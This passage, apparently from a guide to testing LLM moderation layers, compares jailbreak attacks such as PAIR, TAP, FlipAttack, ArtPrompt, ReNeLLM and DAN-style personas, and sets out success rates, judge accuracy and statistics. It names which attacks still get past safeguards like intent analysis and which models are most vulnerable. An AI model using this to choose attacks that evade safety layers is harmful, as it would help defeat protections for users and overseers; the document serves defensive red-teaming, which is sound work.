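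PAIR is this flexible only if the tester runs the search. Replaying prompts saved from an earlier run makes it a static, weaker attack. Of the PAIR prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4, 65% also jailbroke GPT-3.5, but only 2% jailbroke Llama 2 and none jailbroke Claude 2. Anyone reporting that a layer "stops PAIR" should therefore state whether they ran a new search or reused old prompts, and whether the layer was on during the search.

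### Which attacks beat a plain request

The families group attacks by what they try to do, not by whether they still work. The most useful comparison of how well attacks work is *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a study of 19 attacks and 15 defences. All the attacks are direct, meaning that the user is the attacker, and black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the text the model returns. They are also single-turn, so each attempt has to succeed with one prompt, and the study leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation.

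Luo and Han first ran the attacks without any defence on six target models, using 100 harmful goals from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same query budget. A goal counted as broken if any attempt within the budget succeeded. An attack with many variants therefore got fewer repetitions of each, so it gained no extra attempts from having more variants.

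They also sent each goal as an undisguised request, as many times as the group's budget allowed. This baseline shows what an attacker could achieve just by repeating the request. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and includes one attack from a group that attaches ready-made optimised text to the request.

| Prompts allowed per goal | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
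| 5 | Plain request | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | DAN | 0% | 1% |
| 5 | Developer Mode | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | AIM | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | Plain request | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | Adaptive (template with optimised text) | 9% | 44% |
| 36 | Plain request | 8% | 6% |
| 36 | FlipAttack | 80% | 0% |
| 36 | MultiJail | 0% | 0% |
| 36 | CodeAttack | 97% | 24% |
| 36 | SequentialBreak | 98% | 60% |
| 80 | Plain request | 11% | 9% |
| 80 | ReNeLLM | 87% | 12% |
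| 80 | GPTFuzzer | 34% | 1% |
| 80 | TAP | 36% | 17% |
| 80 | PAP (persuasion) | 41% | 3% |

The three personas succeeded once in 600 combinations of persona, model and goal. Plain requests did better on both models, so using these templates made an answer less likely. Luo and Han think this is probably because developers have trained newer models against fixed personas. GPTFuzzer also did worse than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeding on 1 goal while plain requests succeeded on 9.

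The result was quite different on older models. On Vicuna-7B, each of the three personas succeeded on at least 95% of the goals, against 58% for plain requests with the same budget. Testing a moderation layer against personas would therefore have given it many successful attacks to block on Vicuna but none on GPT-4o.

The two newer models are trained to refuse, yet their plain-request scores are above zero. Luo and Han suggest that some of the goals no longer violate the developers' updated policies. If so, the benchmark counts some answers that the developer permits as jailbreaks. When plain requests score 7%, an attack's score of 9% is weak evidence that the attack works.

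Plain requests also succeed more often when repeated. On Vicuna-7B, they succeeded on 58% of goals when the tester could send 5 prompts and 98% when the tester could send 80. TAP, which uses a more elaborate search, succeeded on only 75% with the larger budget. The baseline needs the same budget as the attack, because comparing 80 attempts at an attack with a single plain request would credit the template with successes that came from repetition.

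Plain requests don't always do this well on other benchmarks. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US crimes, PAIR scored highest and plain requests lowest on older Gemini models. Whether a disguise helps should therefore be measured on the chosen target.

### Why the rankings change

FlipAttack broke 80% of the goals on GPT-4o and none on Claude Sonnet 4. ReNeLLM did far better than TAP on GPT-4o but slightly worse on Claude. Adaptive barely beat plain requests on GPT-4o but broke 44% of the goals on Claude. Its name comes from the paper that introduced it; Luo and Han used it as a fixed template with fixed text attached and did not adapt it to a defence. Choosing attacks by their GPT-4o results would have left out Adaptive, the second most successful attack in the table against Claude.

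Part of the variation comes from differences in safety training, but a model's ability may matter too, especially for encoding attacks. Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 each complied with about 32% of individual plain requests, so they were about equally willing to answer. Yet one pass through FlipAttack's variants broke 62% of goals on Vicuna and 91.5% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may have been better at reading the altered text, but Luo and Han didn't test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways.

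The way testers run an attack also matters. Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 94% of goals against GPT-4o, while Luo and Han got 36% with the same attack on a model of the same name. The two studies used different goals and judged success differently. Luo and Han also replaced GPT-4, which had guided the search, with a smaller open model. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed. But a low score for a dynamic attack can mean that the models running the attack were weak, and testers should rule that out before attributing the score to the target or the moderation layer.

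The attacks rank differently again on newer models. Luo and Han later ran five of the attacks on two small models from 2026, using 200 goals from another benchmark, HarmBench. The table shows the results without any added defence.

| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 74% | 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 52% | 92% |
| SequentialBreak | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Refusal suppression | 5% | 66.5% |
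| DSN (transferred optimised text) | 2% | 28.5% |

SequentialBreak, which succeeded almost every time on GPT-4o, scored only 7.5% on GPT-5.4-mini, while Adaptive rose from 9% on the older model to 74% on the newer one. The two experiments used different goals, so the exact differences are uncertain, but this is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. In the full results for these two models, the "baseline" row shows the attack without a defence. Luo and Han report no results for plain requests there, so it is unclear whether the 2% and 5% scores on GPT-5.4-mini reflect any effect of the attack.

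An attack's success rate can differ sharply between neighbouring versions of one model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that PAP, which rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique and never sees the reply, succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The attacker model also changed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain all of the eighteenfold increase. TAP's results changed much less, especially when Franco counted only the attempts that drew a reply, of which 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. A test using only TAP would have missed most of the change.

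### Attacks on the strongest models

Luo and Han mostly avoided the strongest proprietary models because, in pilot runs, these models' own safety mechanisms blocked nearly all the attacks, leaving little for an added defence to stop. They also note that a provider may tighten the filters on an account after repeated violations, so the system under test can change during an experiment.

Success rates aren't near zero for every leading model, however. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models with static attacks on requests about weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. They built the attacks from 67 components, combining them at random for 1,000 attacks and having experts assemble another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain, a looser standard than Anthropic's.

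| Target model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, more than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal, although all of them were static, meaning they did not adjust to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one by random search would cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Static attacks therefore still work well on two of the four models, though they mostly fail on the others.

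Experts found far more jailbreaks than random combinations did, mostly because they concentrated on a small set of effective components. Across the two weaker models and five domains, though, the success rates of the two approaches were closely correlated (rank correlation 0.93). Random combinations may therefore be enough to show in which domains a model is weak, but they will understate how often expert-guided attacks succeed.

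### Building the test set

A sensible first step is to run every candidate attack on the target model without the moderation layer, alongside plain requests with the same budget. Attacks that do no better than the plain requests can be dropped before comparing results with and without the layer, because they give it almost nothing to stop.

The dropped attacks can still be useful for testing a separate input guard, since the tester can check whether the guard blocks a DAN prompt even if the target would have refused it. This check measures what the guard detects, not how much protection it adds. It isn't possible with IA, which gives no separate verdict.

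If too few attacks work on a strong target, the tester may want to use a weaker model. Luo and Han ran their main tests of defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because the attacks succeeded more often there, which left more room to see a difference. This is a reasonable compromise when testing a separate guard, because the guard stays the same, but it is much riskier for IA, where replacing the target also replaces the model that does the analysis.

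The surviving attacks should come from several families, but choosing the highest scorer in each group doesn't guarantee this. Luo and Han's procedure selected Adaptive, DSN, refusal suppression, SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM. Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual language of refusal, and DSN adds text that researchers optimised on other models. The procedure dropped FlipAttack in favour of SequentialBreak because both were in the "disguise" group, and TAP in favour of ReNeLLM because both use a language model to write prompts. The final set therefore contains no encoding or iterative refinement attacks. It suits a study of general-purpose defences, but someone testing whether IA works against ciphers would have to add some. The study didn't include PAIR, CipherChat, ArtPrompt, DeepInception or FuzzLLM, so its results can't show whether those attacks still work.

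Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks by their success on undefended models may miss attacks suited to a particular defence. Wang and colleagues, for example, found ActorAttack far more successful with SmoothLLM than without it. A tester who had dropped the attack because of its modest score on the undefended model would have missed that failure.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. Luo and Han point out that choosing attacks because they beat a certain defence would look like cherry-picking, and that running every attack against every defence would take too many resources. An evaluator with only one layer to test can run each discarded attack on a small sample of goals with the layer switched on, which needs few resources. Any attack that does better than it did on the bare model can then go back into the full test.

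## Deciding what counts as a successful jailbreak

A test of a moderation layer can produce hundreds of answers, and the method used to decide which are successful jailbreaks can change the result as much as the layer does. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four models and scored the answers in several ways. On average, human readers counted 11% of the attempts as successes, while a program that looked for refusal phrases counted 70%.

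### Three outcomes

The target model can still refuse a templated prompt that passes the input guard, or give an answer that is useless to the attacker. A tester can therefore measure success by counting the prompts that pass the guard, the prompts that the model doesn't refuse, or the answers that serve the harmful goal.

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful goals into a template. The guard blocks 40 of the prompts and passes 60. The target model refuses 25 of those and answers the other 35. The tester reads the 35 answers and finds that 9 are off topic, 14 are too vague or inaccurate to use, and 12 give real help.

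| What the tester counts | Rate in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Prompts that pass the guard | 60% |
| Prompts that the model answers | 35% |
| Answers that serve the harmful goal | 12% |

A tester could truthfully say that this template "worked" 60%, 35% or 12% of the time. A tester who left out the blocked and refused prompts would get 34%, or 12 of the 35 answers.

In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues define the Pass Guardrail Rate (PGR) as the share of jailbreak attempts that a guard classifies as safe. They report PGR alongside the attack success rate (ASR) because it measures the guard separately from the target model. Llama Guard passed 95.2% of the Bengali prompts they sent to Llama 3 8B, yet the ASR was only 4.4%, with or without the guard.

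Guards with similar ASRs can also have different PGRs. Averaged over nine attacks, the ASR was 16.3% with Prompt Guard and 15.0% with the intent-analysing version of SelfDefend, but Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of the prompts, compared with 36.1% for SelfDefend. The PGR matters more to a developer who plans to put the guard in front of a less cautious model.

For an output guard, the PGR counts harmful answers that the guard fails to catch, so it isn't comparable with the PGR of an input guard. WildGuard's ASR was about the same whether it checked prompts (14.3%) or answers (15.8%), but its PGR was 35.2% on prompts and 15.8% on answers, which makes it look much better at checking answers. Intent analysis (IA) in its original form has no PGR because it never gives a verdict.

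### Refusal phrases and moderation filters

The cheapest judge is a program that searches each answer for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that this method is fully reproducible but a weak sign of compliance, since a model can avoid refusing without giving a useful answer. In the invented example, a perfect refusal matcher would give a success rate of 35% instead of 12%. Most of the original IA results use this method.

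Testers sometimes use a moderation API, a service that scores text for harmful content, as a judge, but the score doesn't measure whether a response usefully answers a harmful request. Mu points out that an answer can be toxic without addressing the request, and that a dangerous answer can use neutral language. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation API counted only 2% of attempts as successes, far below the human figure. They attribute its errors to irrelevant material in the answers, such as code and role-play.

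A filter is an especially poor judge of a layer that contains the same filter. If a model misses a harmful answer as the output guard, it will probably miss it again as the judge, and the test will overstate how well the layer works.

### Language-model judges

Most recent studies give a language model the harmful goal and the target model's answer and ask whether the attack succeeded. Some use a general model such as GPT-4, often with a scale from 1 to 5. The success rate then depends on the cut-off. Wang and colleagues count only a score of 5 as a success. A general model may refuse to assess harmful text, so Mu used one without safety training. Other studies use a model trained for the task, such as the HarmBench judge, which decides whether an answer is an example of a described harmful behaviour.

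Liu and colleagues tested how far such judges agree with people. They used 200 harmful goals from the AdvBench benchmark to run five attacks: PAIR, TAP, DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests with code and encryption. The targets were Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Five graduate students labelled the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote.

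The paper reports that GPT-4-based judging overstated the attack success rate by an average of 27 percentage points. The GPT-4 judge averaged 38.6% and the human readers 11.1%, so the judge counted about three and a half times as many successes. The averages in the table are calculated from the published results for all 20 combinations of attack and model.

| Judge | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 2.0% |
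| Reference-based judge (Liu and colleagues) | 9.7% |
| Human readers | 11.1% |
| PAIR's own judge | 14.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| HarmBench | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% |
| Refusal phrases | 70.0% |

The GPT-4 judge exaggerated some attacks more than others, enough to reverse the ranking of CodeChameleon and PAIR. It gave CodeChameleon an average ASR of 37.6% and PAIR 31.5%, while human readers gave them 5.8% and 12.0%. A tester who relied on GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that CodeChameleon was the more dangerous attack.

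### Why disguised prompts can produce useless answers

Liu and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories: refusals, off-topic answers, answers too superficial to help, answers with wrong or unworkable instructions, and successes. Superficial answers were a common cause of failure, while wrong instructions were rare.

The attacks failed in different ways. Models other than Vicuna mostly refused PAIR's prompts. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon drew far fewer refusals but more irrelevant and superficial answers. ReNeLLM's rewording sometimes changed the request, for example from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft. CodeChameleon's tasks were too hard for weaker models. Even when a model understood the prompt, it often spent most of its answer on the disguise and said little about the harmful goal.

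All four targets are old or small models, and stronger ones may cope better. *The Jailbreak Tax* was an early attempt to measure the loss. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used questions with known answers, including school mathematics, and made models refuse them so that there was something to jailbreak. The tax is the share of the original model's accuracy that disappears once a jailbreak has succeeded:

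jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

Zhu and colleagues followed this up by testing newer Claude models on five benchmarks of biology and other science. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. One reason is that Opus models can decode ciphers that Haiku can't. With disguises that don't use ciphers, every model larger than Haiku lost less than 10% of its accuracy.

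Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. The tests were also multiple-choice, and writing a complete set of instructions may be harder than picking an answer. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the loss for a version of Opus 4.6 averaged 40%.

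Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of the strongest models stop relying on jailbreaks to make the answers worse. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, jailbreaks got the model to answer much more often than they got a helpful answer. Testers also can't assume that this gap will be as wide for a stronger target.

### Rubrics and reference answers

A rubric makes the judge answer specific questions instead of giving one overall verdict. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the best-known one. Its judge gives refusals a zero. It rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are, then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. In the paper's own comparison, StrongREJECT's scores were closer to human scores than those of any other automated judge.

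Later judges break the task down further. JADES divides the harmful goal into weighted sub-questions and scores the parts of the answer that address each one. JailMeter extracts the relevant passages before judging them, which reduces the influence of the disguise. Liu and colleagues give their judge a reference listing the topics and information that a real answer would contain. Without the reference, the average ASR measured by the same judge rose from 9.7% to 18.5%. This judge closely matched the human readers, but partly because its developers designed it around the same five categories.

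Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES was the most accurate on both, with 92.3% on the set of 400 answers and 95.2% on the set of 330. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Each set came from the developers of one of the judges, but JADES also led on the set from JailMeter's developers. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only English, so it is better evidence for preferring structured judges than for an exact ranking.

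The HarmBench judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the 400 answers. This seems to conflict with the table above, where it counted three times as many successes as the human readers did. Different definitions of success probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues required detailed, accurate guidance, while Mu counted partly successful answers as successes. JailbreakRadar, another judge in Mu's comparison, can accept incomplete or fictionalised information. A tester has to define success before choosing a judge, and should publish the definition.

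Researchers still measure all these judges against human annotators, who are expensive and don't always agree. Three annotators labelled the set of 400 answers, and their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be errors by the annotators.

### Reading a judge's accuracy

While preparing their comparison of attacks and defences, Luo and Han checked four automated judges against their own hand labels for 500 answers, 50 from each of ten experiments. A majority vote of automated judges had already labelled half of each batch as jailbroken and half as not.

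| Judge | Accuracy, no defence | Kappa, no defence | Accuracy, with defence | Kappa, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.0% | 0.64 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 0.64 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% | 0.38 | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 0.34 | 78.7% | 0.57 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an answer "jailbroken". In a sample split about evenly, chance agreement is around 50%. For the HarmBench judge on defended systems, κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

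Kappa is useful because accuracy can overstate how good a judge is when successes are rare. If 5 answers out of 100 are real successes, a judge that labels every answer "failed" is 95% accurate. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so the judge's kappa is zero.

The published accuracies fit a split of 350 answers from undefended systems and 150 from defended ones. If that is right, the HarmBench judge's lead over GPT-4 on defended systems comes from only 8 answers. The 350 would also include answers from four experiments that Luo and Han picked because the automated labels looked doubtful, so the judges may have done better on defended systems because that sample was easier.

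An even split is reasonable for comparing judges, but a test of a good moderation layer produces few successes and many failures. Small error rates then matter a great deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relationship, which in plain terms is:

expected ASR = h × α + f × (1 − α)

α is the true success rate. h is the judge's hit rate, the share of real successes that it recognises, and f is its false alarm rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes.

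Suppose that a hypothetical judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and that a layer cuts the true ASR from 60% to 2%. Without the layer, the measured ASR is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, which is nearly right. With the layer, it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%, of which 9.8 percentage points are false alarms. The measured retained share is therefore 20%, although the true share is 3.3%.

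If both error rates are known, the true success rate can be estimated as α = (ASR − f) ÷ (h − f). The error rates must have been measured on similar answers, and the estimate becomes unreliable when the ASR is close to f. If there are only a few apparent successes, it is simpler for people to read them all, along with a sample of the apparent failures.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the ASR. In Mu's set of 330 answers, people had labelled 73 as successes. The figures for the JailbreakBench judge imply that it found 55 of these, missed 18 and wrongly added 30. Its ASR would have been 26%, close to the 22% from human labels, even though it misjudged 48 answers. Such a judge might give a much less accurate ASR on another attack.

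### What zero successes can show

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate has sampling error, because the tester tries only some of the possible harmful goals. An attack that fails on all 100 goals tested may still have a low but nonzero true success rate.

Let p be the true success rate and n the number of goals, and assume that the goals are independent random draws. The chance of failing on one goal is 1 − p, so the chance of failing on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. If the true success rate were higher, the chance of failing on every goal would be less than 5%.

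(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Goals tested, no successes | 95% upper bound on the true ASR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 400 | 0.75% |

The bound affects the retained share too. In Wang and colleagues' results, WildGuard cut LLM-Fuzzer's ASR from 49% to zero on 100 goals. The true ASR could still be about 3%, which would make the retained share 6%, still a strong result. But if the attack had succeeded on only 9% of goals without the guard and none with it, the retained share could be about 33%. Both calculations treat the rate without the guard as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

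Rates above zero are uncertain as well. Ten successes on 100 goals give a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%, so a layer that scores 10% isn't clearly worse than one that scores 7%.

Attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so sending each of 100 goals ten times is not equivalent to testing 1,000 goals. Benchmarks also contain near-duplicates, which reduce the number of independent goals. The bound applies only to goals like those in the benchmark and to the attack as the tester ran it.

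### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, so a comparison is meaningful only if the probabilities are comparable and each ASR estimates its own probability accurately.

Their analogy is a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one. That result wouldn't show that the new drug is better, even with larger samples, because two-year survival and three-year survival are different outcomes.

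They found this mistake in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with ASRs of 89% and 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers per goal for the first attack and picked the most promising, but only one per goal for the second. The gap therefore can't show which attack is better.

The goals in a benchmark can also differ in ways that the ASR doesn't show. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, on which plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy. According to Luo and Han, the 2025 benchmark GuidedBench is meant to avoid this problem by keeping only direct, answerable goals that modern models refuse when asked plainly.

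Even with the same goals and the same judge, a comparison can be unfair because the judge can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. In practice, researchers found that two of their judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error on other models.

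This argument is about rates. It doesn't undermine red teaming as a search for weaknesses, because one confirmed harmful answer proves that a system can fail, whatever the judge's average accuracy. It also doesn't rule out every comparison, since a test that changes only the moderation layer avoids most of these problems.

The judge's errors can change when the moderation layer is on. For example, a guard may replace the answer with a stock message that the judge has never seen. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. By the same reasoning, testers should check a sample of answers by hand both with and without the layer.

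## Running the test with and without intent analysis

Zhuang, Jin and colleagues ran eight published attacks against GPT-4o with and without intent analysis (IA) in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (*Findings* of EMNLP, November 2025). With IA, the attacks retained between 0% and 93% of their effectiveness, so a tester who tried only one or two of them could have concluded that IA stops attacks completely or that it barely weakens them.

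The harmful goals came from four benchmarks: 520 from AdvBench, 400 from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 160 from JAMBench. JailbreakBench borrows some of its goals from AdvBench and HarmBench, so agreement between the benchmarks is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. For the intent analysis layer, Zhuang and colleagues cite the two-pass method of Zhang and colleagues, but they don't print the instructions they used, so nobody can check how closely they followed the original.

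### What survived

Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent without IA and then with it, followed by the retained share in brackets.

| Family | Attack | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | JAMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario nesting | ReNeLLM | 96.73 → 1.34 (1%) | 79.50 → 1.50 (2%) | 96.00 → 7.00 (7%) | 81.25 → 5.00 (6%) |
| Scenario nesting | DeepInception | 93.65 → 7.50 (8%) | 91.50 → 32.75 (36%) | 94.00 → 11.00 (12%) | 88.13 → 15.00 (17%) |
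| Encoding and disguise | CipherChat | 42.12 → 1.15 (3%) | 33.75 → 2.25 (7%) | 58.00 → 0.00 (0%) | 55.62 → 1.25 (2%) |
| Encoding and disguise | FlipAttack | 90.38 → 76.35 (84%) | 76.50 → 63.50 (83%) | 87.00 → 68.00 (78%) | 71.88 → 42.50 (59%) |
| Encoding and disguise | ArtPrompt | 61.92 → 57.69 (93%) | 51.00 → 45.00 (88%) | 48.00 → 40.00 (83%) | 21.88 → 17.50 (80%) |
| Iterative refinement | PAIR | 22.50 → 5.77 (26%) | 31.25 → 10.75 (34%) | 30.00 → 4.00 (13%) | 19.38 → 3.75 (19%) |
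| Iterative refinement | TAP | 25.00 → 1.73 (7%) | 14.00 → 0.00 (0%) | 33.00 → 2.00 (6%) | 23.12 → 0.00 (0%) |
| Template fuzzing | FuzzLLM | 7.69 → 0.00 (0%) | 13.00 → 0.50 (4%) | 11.00 → 0.00 (0%) | 8.13 → 1.25 (15%) |

Intent analysis changed the results most for ReNeLLM, which succeeded on 503 of the 520 AdvBench goals without it and 7 with it. FlipAttack succeeded on nearly as many goals without intent analysis, 470, but still succeeded on 397 with it.

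Averaging across attacks hides this split. The mean ASR on AdvBench fell by about two-thirds, from 55% to 19%. IA stopped most of the successes from six of the attacks, while the other two, ArtPrompt and FlipAttack, account for almost nine-tenths of the successes that remained.

Zhuang and colleagues designed their own attack to disguise intent, and it still succeeded against models with IA on 87% to 97% of the goals in each benchmark.

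### Checking the explanations

Zhuang and colleagues offer plausible reasons for most of these results. But some of the reasons don't fit the numbers, and nobody has tested any of them by removing the supposed cause and rerunning the attack.

The paper groups CipherChat and FlipAttack as encoding methods that "still show partial effectiveness", provided that the target model can decode the text. This describes FlipAttack well but not CipherChat, which kept at most 7% of its success on any benchmark. Failure to decode can't easily explain the difference, because GPT-4o evidently decoded CipherChat's prompts well enough to answer many of them when IA was off. ArtPrompt also disguises the text of the request, and it kept more of its success than any other attack. The use of encoding is therefore a very poor predictor of whether an attack will survive IA.

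One way to investigate would be to read the intentions that GPT-4o stated in the first pass, which Zhuang and colleagues don't report. If GPT-4o named the harmful goal behind CipherChat's prompts but missed the one behind FlipAttack's, then IA would be working as designed, and FlipAttack would be exploiting a gap in the analysis. If it named the goal in both cases and then answered FlipAttack anyway, the problem would lie in the second pass.

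The explanation for PAIR and TAP is that a recent upgrade lets GPT-4o reply with harmless guidance when a prompt pushes it to begin its answer agreeably. That might explain why both attacks did poorly on GPT-4o without IA. But the upgrade changed GPT-4o itself, so it should have been present both with and without IA, and it can't explain why IA lowered the success rates further. It also doesn't explain why PAIR kept 13% to 34% of its success while TAP, which supposedly failed for the same reason, kept 7% at most.

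The paper identifies the target only as "GPT-4o", without a dated version, and doesn't report whether the runs with and without intent analysis took place at the same time. If OpenAI updated the model partway through, some of the apparent effect of intent analysis would be due to the update. Testers can easily avoid this problem by fixing the model version, or by alternating between the two conditions when the provider doesn't offer fixed versions.

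The paper attributes ArtPrompt's continued success against intent analysis (IA) to the fact that it tries several variants and counts a success if any of them works. Nobody has yet checked this explanation by scoring each variant separately with IA on and off.

FuzzLLM is a different case because it had already failed on 87% to 92% of the goals before anyone added IA. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that fuzzing with templates has largely lost its power, and their figures support that for GPT-4o. IA did stop nearly all of the remaining attacks (successes on AdvBench fell from 40 to none), but it would be wrong to list FuzzLLM among the attacks that IA defeated. The smaller benchmarks also can't measure IA's effect precisely. On JailbreakBench, the rate fell from 11% to zero on 100 goals, but by the rule of three the true rate with IA could still be 3%, a retained share of 27%.

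The scenario-nesting results fit the theory behind intent analysis best. ReNeLLM and DeepInception both wrap the request in an innocent-looking task, and both lost most of their effectiveness when the model had to describe the user's intent.

DeepInception's results also depend on the goals. With IA, it kept 8% of its success on AdvBench and 36% on HarmBench, although its success rate without IA was almost the same on both. Each set has at least 400 goals, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps more of HarmBench's goals sound acceptable once the model has stated them plainly, but this is a guess, because the paper doesn't break its results down by type of goal. HarmBench isn't harder for IA across all attacks, since ReNeLLM kept only 2% of its success there and TAP kept none. Testing on AdvBench alone would have made IA look much more effective against DeepInception than it was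 on HarmBench.

### Who judged which attack

Zhuang and colleagues used different judges across the eight attacks. They scored PAIR with the JailbreakBench judge, TAP with GPT-4o, ArtPrompt and FlipAttack with GPT-4, and ReNeLLM with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They scored CipherChat, DeepInception and FuzzLLM with their own judge, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Using different judges affects the retained share less than the ranking of the attacks. Each retained share compares an attack with itself, so a judge's consistent bias towards generosity or strictness partly cancels out. But the table can't show that ReNeLLM is stronger than FlipAttack on the bare model, because different models judged their success. TAP has an additional problem, since GPT-4o was both the target and the judge.

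Zhuang and colleagues' own judge is lenient. It counts a reply as a success if it correctly answers the request or adds detail to it, and as a failure if it contains one of a few stock refusal phrases. A reply that avoids those phrases and offers some safe, general information could pass. For their own attack, the judge also compared the reply with the reworded request rather than the original harmful goal. If the rewording had removed the harm, a harmless answer could still count as a success. The paper doesn't specify which version of the request the judge was given for CipherChat, DeepInception and FuzzLLM.

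They did run the judge on two other models, but only for their own attack and only on JailbreakBench. This changed the measured rate by four to six percentage points. It is a weak check on the rule, because any model that follows a lenient rule will judge leniently.

### The plain-request row

Another table in the paper gives some idea of how lenient this judge is. One row uses no rewording, which is the closest the paper comes to sending plain requests. These requests succeeded on 36.54% of the AdvBench goals, 48.75% on HarmBench, 36% on JailbreakBench and 65% on JAMBench.

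PAIR reached only 22.50% on AdvBench, and both PAIR and TAP did worse than plain requests on all four benchmarks. Taken literally, these results mean that asking GPT-4o plainly works better than letting another model search for a jailbreak.

This comparison isn't valid. The JailbreakBench judge scored PAIR, and Zhuang and colleagues' own judge scored the plain requests. PAIR could also make up to 90 attempts per goal, while the general limit in Zhuang and colleagues' system was 5. The extra attempts should have favoured PAIR, so the difference in judges is the more likely explanation for the result.

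In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, plain requests failed on all of the same 100 JailbreakBench goals against GPT-4.1 mini, whereas Zhuang and colleagues recorded a 36% success rate against GPT-4o. This is only a loose comparison because both the targets and the judges differ. The other study counted only answers with the highest possible harmfulness score.

CipherChat, DeepInception and FuzzLLM can be compared most fairly with the plain requests, because the same judge scored all of them. FuzzLLM did far worse than the plain requests on every benchmark, which suggests its templates made GPT-4o more likely to treat the requests as harmful. CipherChat beat the plain requests on AdvBench and JailbreakBench but not on the other two, and DeepInception beat them easily on all four.

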